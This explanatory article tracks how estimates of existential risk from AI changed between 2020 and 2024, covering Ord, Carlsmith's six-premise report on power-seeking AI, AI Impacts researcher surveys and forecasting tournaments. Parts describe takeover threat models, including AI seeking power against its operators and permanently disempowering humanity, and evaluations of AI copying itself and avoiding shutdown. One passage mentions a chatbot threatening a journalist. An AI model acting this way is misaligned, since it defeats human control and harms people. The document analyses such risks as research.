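# How Published Estimates of Existential Risk from AI Changed Between 2020 and 2024

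## What the estimates measure, and how Ord and Carlsmith restated theirs

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Since 2020, a number of researchers and forecasters have published a probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause one, and a few of them gave more than one estimate before the end of 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord kept his estimate about the same, while Joe Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, more than doubled his. In surveys of AI researchers run by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, but the mean on the same question fell between 2022 and 2023. The other estimates come from panels of forecasters.

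### Stated probabilities and how to compare them

Each of these figures is a subjective probability, a person's degree of confidence expressed as a number. No one can derive a rate from past AI catastrophes, as an insurer does from house fires. "P(doom)", short for probability of doom, is now a mainstream term, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks it as a number that people make up when there are too many considerations to hold in mind. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had already defended giving such numbers on the grounds that readers can't tell what an author means by a phrase like "significant risk", whereas a rough number lets them see where they disagree. That is a sound reason to use numbers for communication, but the numbers still can't be checked, since they concern a single event that may be decades away.

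An estimate also needs a horizon, the period it covers. "10% by 2070" is more pessimistic than "10% within the next 100 years". A group's estimate depends on which average is used. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean is 20%. If the highest answer falls to 32%, the mean halves to 10% and the median stays at 5%.

Two estimates can show a shift in opinion only if the same source gave both in answer to the same question. Ord gave 10% in 2020 and Carlsmith gave about 5% in 2021, but they had asked different questions, and neither had changed his mind. Plotting the two figures in order could wrongly suggest that concern had halved in a year.

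### Toby Ord from 2020 onwards

In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" within the next 100 years at 1 in 10. He put the chance from all causes over the same period at about 1 in 6, the figure in the headline of AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). AI accounts for most of that total. Ord put engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks at about 1 in 30 each, other human-made risks together at 1 in 50, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

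Ord started his AI estimate from what he took to be the expert community's view that there was roughly an even chance of AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task arriving within the century. His final estimate of 1 in 10 therefore implies roughly a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if such agents arrive.

Ord cautioned that his numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude, and that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MichaelA (2020) doubted that anyone could know even the order of magnitude of such risks, however long they had studied them. He also noted that Ord had not said exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. The core case is a system that pursues its own goals against its operators. The label might also include well-meaning systems that make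 catastrophic mistakes, obedient systems controlled by a malicious operator, or systems that destabilise nuclear strategy without having any goals of their own. Passages in the book support both the narrower and the broader reading. This ambiguity complicates later comparisons, because an author's estimate can stay the same while the set of dangers it covers grows or shrinks.

Ord returned to four of the risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave at EA Global: Bay Area on 4 February 2024, about five years after he finished writing *The Precipice*. He singled out three developments related to AI.

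The first was that language models replaced game-playing agents as the leading work on general AI. When Ord wrote the book, that work used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. AlphaGo and its successors learned this way to outmanoeuvre an opponent in a virtual world. Such systems had no information about human values, and nobody knew how to supply it. The classic threat scenario, which Ord had taken from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, concerns powerful agents of roughly this kind. Language models instead learn by predicting around a trillion words of human text, and they are not agents by default. Ord drew two hopeful conclusions. One is that developers might use a safe, non-agent system to help with safety work on agents, or governments might outlaw advanced agents and allow other systems. The other is that the training text contains a great deal of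 information about ethics, so the problem becomes how to make a system act on it.

He also expected training on human writing to raise a model's abilities quickly towards the human level, but perhaps not far beyond it, because the text itself is at that level. Ord saw drawbacks as well. People would probably manage to build agents out of language models, and the models need so much computing power that laboratories that had been cautious and rather academic had come to depend on corporate partners who wanted products quickly. He called the net effect of the shift "quite mixed".

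The second development was racing, which Ord called simply bad. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had been competing for some years, but in 2023 the largest companies in the world joined them. Microsoft challenged Google's search business with a chatbot that threatened a journalist over a critical story, and Google merged its two AI laboratories to build and release larger models faster. Ord feared that companies with less understanding of the danger would push the laboratories into riskier releases, resist regulation and make it harder to stop in an emergency.

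The good news was in governance. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. ChatGPT was released a month later, and public concern rose with it. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, voiced deep concern and joined many others in signing a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That autumn President Biden signed an executive order on frontier AI, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the American and British governments each set up a safety institute.

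The most useful idea in the talk for reading any revised estimate is that an estimate can change because the risk itself changed or because the evidence about it did. Ord judged that the existential risk from climate change had gone down for both reasons. Humanity's response had lowered emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which made catastrophe less likely. Separately, climate scientists had narrowed the likely range for how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide produces, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which meant that the worst cases had been less likely all along.

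Ord did not sort the AI developments in this way, but racing and governance are things people did, so they changed the risk. The arrival of language models looks more like a change in the evidence. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord stressed that no one had pursued systems that imitate humans for the sake of safety; that route turned out to be the easiest. On this reading, developers learned something about the technology that was already true in 2020.

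Ord gave no new numbers in 2024. He reminded the audience that his old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and said that "none of them have moved that far". He thought nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen. He saw "lots of changes, but no clear direction for the overall risk" for pandemics and AI.

Rounding to the nearest factor of ten means picking whichever of 1 in 1, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on is closest on a multiplicative scale. The boundary between two neighbours is a factor of √10, about 3.16, from each, so "1 in 10" covers roughly 3% to 32%. Ord's belief could have doubled from 10% to 20% without changing the rounded figure. A commenter on MichaelA's post pointed out that the "factor of 3" in the book is just this rounding margin.

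The word "usually" allows for exceptions, and 1 in 30 for pandemics is one, since it is a finer step. If Ord was choosing among 1 in 3, 1 in 10 and 1 in 30, the range that rounds to 1 in 10 for AI narrows to about 6% to 18%. A rise from 10% to 20% would then change his stated figure, but a rise from 8% to 16% would not. Either way, his 2024 statement shows only that his estimate did not change dramatically.

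Ord has discussed the question several times since, but in the three conversations described here he did not replace his 2020 estimate of 1 in 10. When the interviewer for 80,000 Hours asked whether it had drifted up or down, he answered "I'm not sure". He weighed the lucky features of language models against the racing and the signs that companies would cut corners to win. In November 2025, on the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he said that the case for AI risk was less speculative than it had been in 2020 and that AI currently posed the most risk. He also thought that newer training methods had made the models more like agents again, which reverses part of the good news from the year before. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), a summary based on a July 2026 interview, gives an estimate of timing, not risk. Ord's median date for AI capable of taking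 over the world is 2038, with an 80% range that runs from about three years to more than a century.

### Joe Carlsmith's six premises and the note of May 2022

Carlsmith's April 2021 report estimates the risk from what he calls APS systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make and carry out plans, taking account of how power over people works. He splits the path from such systems to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises hold.

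| Premise | Carlsmith's credence, 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
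| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40%, the third and the fifth, lower the total the most. On the third, Carlsmith expected a fully safe system to be very hard to build. He was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, because testing should expose many problems and companies have reasons not to release something dangerous. On the fifth, he thought that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the end of human control, and that people might well contain the damage before it went that far.

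He said he held these estimates loosely. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit the premises. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was foremost in his mind. The result ranged from about 1% with optimistic values for every premise to about 40% with pessimistic ones. In the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), his forum post inviting feedback, he gave the low end as 0.1%.

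One commenter there, whom Carlsmith addresses as Rob, thought the answer far too low. He argued that a 5% chance of disaster implies 95% confidence that disaster will not happen, which is a lot of confidence about an open question. He suspected the method, because someone who breaks a claim into many steps and hesitates to give any step a very high probability will get a small product on almost any subject. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real problem, but replied that a single overall guess can err in the other direction by hiding how many things must all go wrong. As a check, he had restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. The check is weak, as he partly conceded in the report, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

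In May 2022, Carlsmith added a short note to the report, writing that his estimate had risen since April 2021 to more than 10% by 2070. Public excitement over ChatGPT cannot explain the change, because OpenAI released it six months later, in November. Carlsmith gave no reasons in the note. He wrote that the probabilities had "shifted", but he did not publish a new set of premises, and the section that explains the probabilities still gives the 2021 values.

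Moving from 5.1% to 10% requires almost doubling the total. Raising premise 1 or premise 4 to certainty would bring it to only 7.9%, and premises 2 and 6 have even less room to rise. A change to a single premise would have been enough only if premise 3 or premise 5 had risen from 40% to about 78%. Smaller increases in several premises could also have done it. For example, credences of 75%, 85%, 50%, 70%, 50% and 95% multiply to 10.6%, and each is within ten points of its 2021 value. A reader of the note cannot tell which of these happened. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, later gave their own answers to Carlsmith's premises, but the only breakdown in the report from Carlsmith himself predates his change of mind.

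Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection. In the conclusion, which he quoted when he announced the shorter version, he again put the risk at "greater than 10%". But the estimate now covered his own lifetime instead of the period to 2070, and it was for the permanent and involuntary disempowerment of humanity, without the further step that this counts as an existential catastrophe. The second change makes little difference, because he had given that step a probability of 95%. The first could matter more if he expects to live well past 2070. Since "greater than 10%" sets only a minimum, his estimate could have stayed the same or kept rising.

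### Horizons and definitions compared

Carlsmith took his definition of existential catastrophe from Ord, who counts extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. But Carlsmith counted only catastrophes caused by misaligned systems that seek power, and left out cases where AI helps the wrong people take control. Ord's category may be wider. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* he listed four routes to disaster, including human power grabs and AI-assisted bioweapons, and said he did not know which posed the most risk.

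Ord's estimate covers the century from 2020, while Carlsmith's first estimate ended in 2070, less than fifty years after he wrote. People who quote the figures tend to overlook this difference. In the forum thread, even Carlsmith gave Ord's estimate as 10% by 2100, which is twenty years too early. Ord's 1 in 10, spread evenly over the century, comes to about 5% for the first fifty years, almost exactly Carlsmith's figure in 2021. Ord never said that the risk was spread evenly, so the match may be an accident. Still, it suggests that their estimates were close at the start, and that Carlsmith was probably more worried than Ord after May 2022.

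Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates changed differently partly because the two report their numbers differently. On a scale of whole factors of ten, Carlsmith's original 5% rounds to 1 in 10, as does any revised figure up to about 32%. His doubling would not have shown if he had published on that scale.

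## AI researchers' answers in the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

Ord and Carlsmith each gave their own estimate. Katja Grace of AI Impacts put the same question about the long-run effects of advanced AI to hundreds of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022, and to thousands in 2023. The 2022 survey closed almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey took place about eleven months after the release. The researchers' risk estimates in 2023 were about the same as in 2022 or lower, depending on the question, which suggests that ChatGPT and the public warnings that followed did not make them more pessimistic.

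### The respondents and the question

The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers from the same two conferences, because it was sharing its list of addresses with another survey. In 2023 it invited everyone it could reach from six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025 version) reports on both of the later surveys.

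| Survey | Dates | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Answers on long-run impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | 2 | 352 | 21% | 355 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | 2 | 738 | 17% | 559 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2,704 |

The count of 355 comes from Grace's 2017 blog post *AI hopes and fears in numbers* and is slightly higher than the total in the paper.

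Respondents first read a definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes for its overall long-run impact on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

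The question has no time limit, and respondents are told to assume that HLMI will exist, so their answers leave out any doubt about whether it will. The survey's 5% is therefore not comparable with Carlsmith's 5% from 2021, which would have been about 8% if he had assumed that the AI systems he considered would arrive. "Extremely bad" is also vaguer than "existential catastrophe". The question gives extinction only as an example, so a respondent may have had a lesser disaster in mind.

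### A constant median and a falling mean

The median answer for the extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. The table below gives the 2016 medians, the 2022 means from AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), and the 2023 results from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Long-run impact of HLMI | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
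|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

Researchers became more pessimistic between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, both of which were conducted before ChatGPT's release. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and the share who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% to 9%. Grace called this last group the "new big black bar of doom" on the chart of individual answers.

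This trend reversed in 2023, when the mean probability for the extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The most pessimistic group probably shrank too. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about one in ten respondents in 2023 gave the extremely bad outcome at least 25%. Most of the lost probability went to the neutral and moderately good outcomes, since the mean for "extremely good" also fell slightly.

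The median stayed at 5% in all three surveys because people answer in round numbers, so answers above and below 5% could change considerably without moving it. Grace (2022), which reported the first results of the 2022 survey, found that 25% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome no chance at all and 48% gave it 10% or more. The middle respondent was therefore only just inside the cluster around 5%. If another 3% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. In the 2023 survey, the group answering 10% or more was ten percentage points smaller, and the middle respondent was still in the cluster around 5%.

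The 2016 mean cannot be calculated from the published figures. The 2017 paper gives medians but no means for this question, and the later papers compare 2016 with 2022 and 2023 by the median. With a median of 5% and 3% of respondents answering 50% or above, the 2016 mean could be anywhere between about 4% and 29%. It was probably lower than the 2022 mean of 14%, because the 9% of respondents who answered at least 50% in 2022 account for at least 4.5 of those 14 points, and that group was a third of the size in 2016. The mean therefore probably rose from 2016 to 2022 before it fell, but the rise is an inference.

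### The questions about extinction

In 2022 Grace decided that "extremely bad" was too ambiguous and added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording is closer to existential catastrophe, although it leaves out permanent dystopias in which people keep some power. Each respondent saw only one version of the question. In the first version, the cause was "future AI advances", and in the second it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third version, added in 2023, was the same as the first but covered only the next 100 years.

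| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, both years | Answers, 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% | 149 and 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% | 162 and 661 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | 14.4% | 5% (2023 only) | 655 |

One mean rose by half a point and the other fell by about one point. Neither change means much, because so few people answered in 2022 that each of that year's means could be off by three or four points by chance. The median for extinction through loss of control is twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so should not be more likely. Grace attributes this to different people answering the two versions and to the middle of the group being close to the divide between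 5% and 10%.

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey answered both the impact question and one of the extinction questions. The mean was 9% for an extremely bad outcome but 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, even though the latter sounds narrower. The two could be consistent if respondents feared AI systems that fall short of HLMI, but the layout of the questions is a simpler explanation. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes in the impact question, which leaves less for the worst one than filling in a single blank does.

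Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer to the impact question fell from 14%, while the mean answer to the extinction question showed no real change and stood at 16.2% in 2023. Comparing the 14% with the 16.2% wrongly suggests growing alarm, because the figures come from different questions. The 2023 survey's headline finding, that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, can mislead in the same way. The 51% comes from the loss-of-control question, while the 48% that AI Impacts publicised in 2022 comes from the impact question, for which the 2023 figure was 38%.

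Mixing medians with means is even more misleading. The news site Inverse reported the 2016 medians as what researchers said "on average". A reader who remembers that "average" of 5% and then sees the 2023 mean of 9% will conclude that the estimate nearly doubled. It would seem to have tripled if the reader compared it with the 16.2% mean on the extinction question. Adding other surveys to the comparison creates more false trends. When Baobao Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, so a chart that included their result would show the estimate falling by more than half and then recovering by 2022.

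### Nearer dates for HLMI

Researchers' forecasts of timing did change, mostly between 2022 and 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Between the last two surveys, forecasts also moved earlier for 21 of the 32 specific tasks included in both, though the average shift across all 32 was only one year earlier.

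The forecast dates depend heavily on wording. Respondents who estimated when every occupation could be automated, which is nearly the same thing as HLMI, gave a combined date of 2116. But that was 48 years earlier than the date given in 2022, so forecasts moved earlier under both wordings.

Researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner but did not think it more dangerous. These answers can be consistent because the impact question concerns only how HLMI would turn out if it arrived, while the expected date affects the chance that it arrives within some period. An estimate with a time limit, such as Carlsmith's for 2070, multiplies the chance of arrival by the chance of a bad outcome given arrival. An earlier expected date would raise the probability of his first premise and could leave the other five unchanged.

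The survey's own figures give a rough idea of the sizes involved. In 2022 the chance of HLMI by 2060 was 50% and the mean for an extremely bad outcome was 14%, so the chance that HLMI would arrive by 2060 and then turn out extremely badly was about 7%. In 2023 the second number was 9%. To keep the product at 7%, the chance of HLMI by 2060 would have had to rise to 78%. (This treats the group's averages as one person's beliefs, which is a simplification.)

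Nearer dates could still make HLMI look more dangerous, because they leave less time to learn how to control it. If respondents reasoned this way in 2023, other considerations outweighed it. Expected dates and pessimism changed quite separately over the seven years. Between 2016 and 2022, the group of extreme pessimists tripled while the expected date barely changed. In 2023, the date moved much closer and pessimism eased.

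### Changes in who answered

More than 40% of the 2023 respondents had not published at NeurIPS or ICML, so a different mix of people might explain the lower mean. Grace and colleagues found the two groups' opinions very similar, but their published comparison covers forecast dates, where the groups differed by about three months on HLMI, and leaves out the impact question. The new venues are still unlikely to explain the whole fall, because if the NeurIPS and ICML authors had again averaged 14% in 2023, everyone else would have had to average about 2% to bring the overall mean down to 9%.

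A less noticed change is that 97% of respondents answered the impact question in 2023, up from 76% (559 of 738) in 2022. The share who finished the survey rose from 73% to 95%. If all 179 people who didn't answer the question in 2022 had answered 0%, that year's mean would have been about 10.6%, and the share giving at least 10% would have been about 36%, slightly below the 2023 figure. That assumption is extreme, and nobody knows what those people thought, but a milder version of it could explain part of the fall in the mean from 14% to 9%. The extinction questions also showed no matching drop. The fall is therefore weaker evidence of a change of mind than the sample sizes suggest. Including the missing people would raise the 2022 mean substantially only if they had been much more worried than those who answered.

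### People who did not reply

At least 79% of the people invited to each survey did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, all the risk estimates would be too high. Grace answered this criticism in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods. The 2023 invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients had little reason to expect questions about extinction. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

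Her best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median on the extinction questions was also 5%, compared with 9% for respondents who had thought more about the subject. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have joined because of it. This is a good defence of the median but a weaker one of the mean, which a small number of highly worried people can raise.

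*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* contains contradictory figures for the impact question. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%. In another, the median probability among those who had "thought more" is 5%. These figures cannot both be true of the same group, so the 71% is best left out of any argument about selection.

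The known differences between people who replied and people who did not would bias the results in different directions. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply in 2023, and those who did gave a higher median estimate for extinction, 10%, so more replies from this group would raise the overall estimates. Women were also less likely to reply, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. The bias affects comparisons between years only if it changed, and the modest decline in response rates gives no strong reason to think that it did.

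### The wording experiment

A more serious doubt is whether "5%" expresses a belief at all. Grace had already warned on the results page for the first survey, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), that the figure "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something". In an experiment reported in 2023 with the results of a forecasting tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues found that asking the question differently lowered estimates of extinction risk from AI by a factor of almost a million among members of the public with college degrees. Those who gave the very low estimates had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had answered in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. A millionfold reduction would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

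Grace replied in the *FAQ* that a researcher who meant 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. If 5% stood for something tiny, the many answers of 10% or 50% would also be hard to interpret. She added that, to her knowledge, the effect had appeared only once, and that nobody had shown the lower answers to be more reliable. Finally, people who have thought a lot about AI risk have presumably come across other unlikely events, yet their estimates are similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher.

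The point about whole numbers rules out the explanation that respondents round very small probabilities up to 5%. But they may have no settled number in mind and take their sense of scale from the question, in which case asking for a percentage would draw different answers from mentioning a lightning strike. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, though they expect training in quantitative subjects to limit it. The obvious test would be to put both wordings to a random sample of researchers.

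The experiment casts much more doubt on the level of the estimates than on comparisons between years, because AI Impacts kept the wording of the impact question the same. However, it suggests another reason the median stayed steady. If people write 5% just to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", many could become somewhat more or less worried without changing their answer.

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, and its results could show whether the lower mean lasted. In October 2025 she wrote that they were "coming soon". The AI Impacts blog lists no later post and no results from that survey.

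## Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts sent a questionnaire to thousands of researchers. Forecasting panels are much smaller, but their members spend dozens of hours on the questions, read one another's arguments and can revise their answers. None of the panels that answered the same question about catastrophe twice became clearly more worried after ChatGPT. One study followed 22 people through April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Those who were already worried lowered their estimates, and the sceptics barely changed theirs.

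### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other posts by the institute reverse these numbers.

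The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). In the later stages, superforecasters and experts argued with each other. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Since it could not wait until 2100 to pay out, it had participants predict one another's answers to the long-term questions and rewarded the most accurate predictions.

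Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these medians for the two groups:

| Caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (death of at least a tenth of humanity) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (or fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 0.38% | 3% |

The extinction question is much narrower than one about existential catastrophe, because it leaves out permanent dystopias and any loss of control that people survive. Many participants gave low answers for this reason, arguing that an AI system would have little to gain from hunting down the last people in remote places.

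Participants made their final forecasts by 31 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The tournament's forecasts are therefore a baseline and cannot reflect any reaction to ChatGPT.

Few participants changed their minds after months of debate, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The journal version of the results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), likewise found that neither side materially changed the other's views.

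The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of every risk. This would support the low estimates if people who predict opinions well also predict the future well, but nobody has shown this for events so far away. The pattern may also reflect how well the superforecasters know each other. They did better than the experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small circle who often discuss forecasts together.

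Ord's and Carlsmith's figures may have influenced the answers, since both were in the background material for the AI question. One participant, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others saw these figures as the alarmist position and did not want to go above it. A reader of the results noticed that four of the seven earlier estimates in the material were exactly 5%, and thought the experts had been reluctant to move far from that number. A participant also recalled that roughly one in eight members of one group had used Carlsmith's method with their own numbers. These accounts don't prove that the earlier figures influenced the answers, but they make the tournament a poor independent check on Ord or Carlsmith.

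The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. One commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been more open to unusual ideas about the future than their colleagues.

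### Sceptics and concerned experts in spring 2023

Some readers of the tournament results, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk. The tournament had 59 questions, which left little time for each. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a smaller study on AI alone to test whether longer and better discussion would bring the two sides closer to agreement.

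The organisers recruited 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of this second group.

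The sceptics first read writings on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had suggested. The two groups debated on a private forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for facts that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

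In this study, an existential catastrophe by 2100 meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This definition is broader than the tournament's extinction question but narrower than Ord's and Carlsmith's definition. It excludes a future in which AI systems permanently rule over billions of people.

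| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and a sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error, so the group's median rose while its mean fell.

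Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public gave AI risk after GPT-4's release. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more achievable. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk even more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", so that change seems to reflect a gap in the original reasoning as much as a response to the news.

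One of the other three had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, and another gave no reason. The third had moved some probability from extinction or collapse to an AI takeover that people survive. That person's estimate might not have fallen under Carlsmith's definition, which counts permanent disempowerment.

These are small numbers, and the organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so their average is not evidence of what forecasters in general think. Still, the study is unusual because the same people answered the same question twice and explained the difference. The concerned participants who cited the aftermath of GPT-4 became less worried, even though GPT-4 was a large advance in what AI could do.

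The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and more outcomes. For the next thousand years, and for outcomes that included a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement about the risk by 2100 was therefore about how soon this change would happen.

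### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. Concerned participants would be reassured if years of further progress produced no such finding. But the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

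Both groups thought it would be highly informative to know whether their own peers would change their estimates by 2030. The authors suggest that people may defer to the opinions of their social or intellectual circle, or may reason that if people whose judgement they trust have changed their minds, surprising information must have emerged. The authors think the second explanation is more likely, but the study could not distinguish between the two.

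Ten revised estimates may not be ten separate pieces of evidence. If people mostly follow their peers, ten revisions within one circle could all stem from one person's change of mind. Under the explanation the authors favor, ten people could still be responding to the same piece of news.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Another group of superforecasters worked through Carlsmith's six premises. Open Philanthropy, his employer at the time, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to review his report. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, answered on their own in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could update their answers a final time in May 2023, after the release.

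| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
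| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

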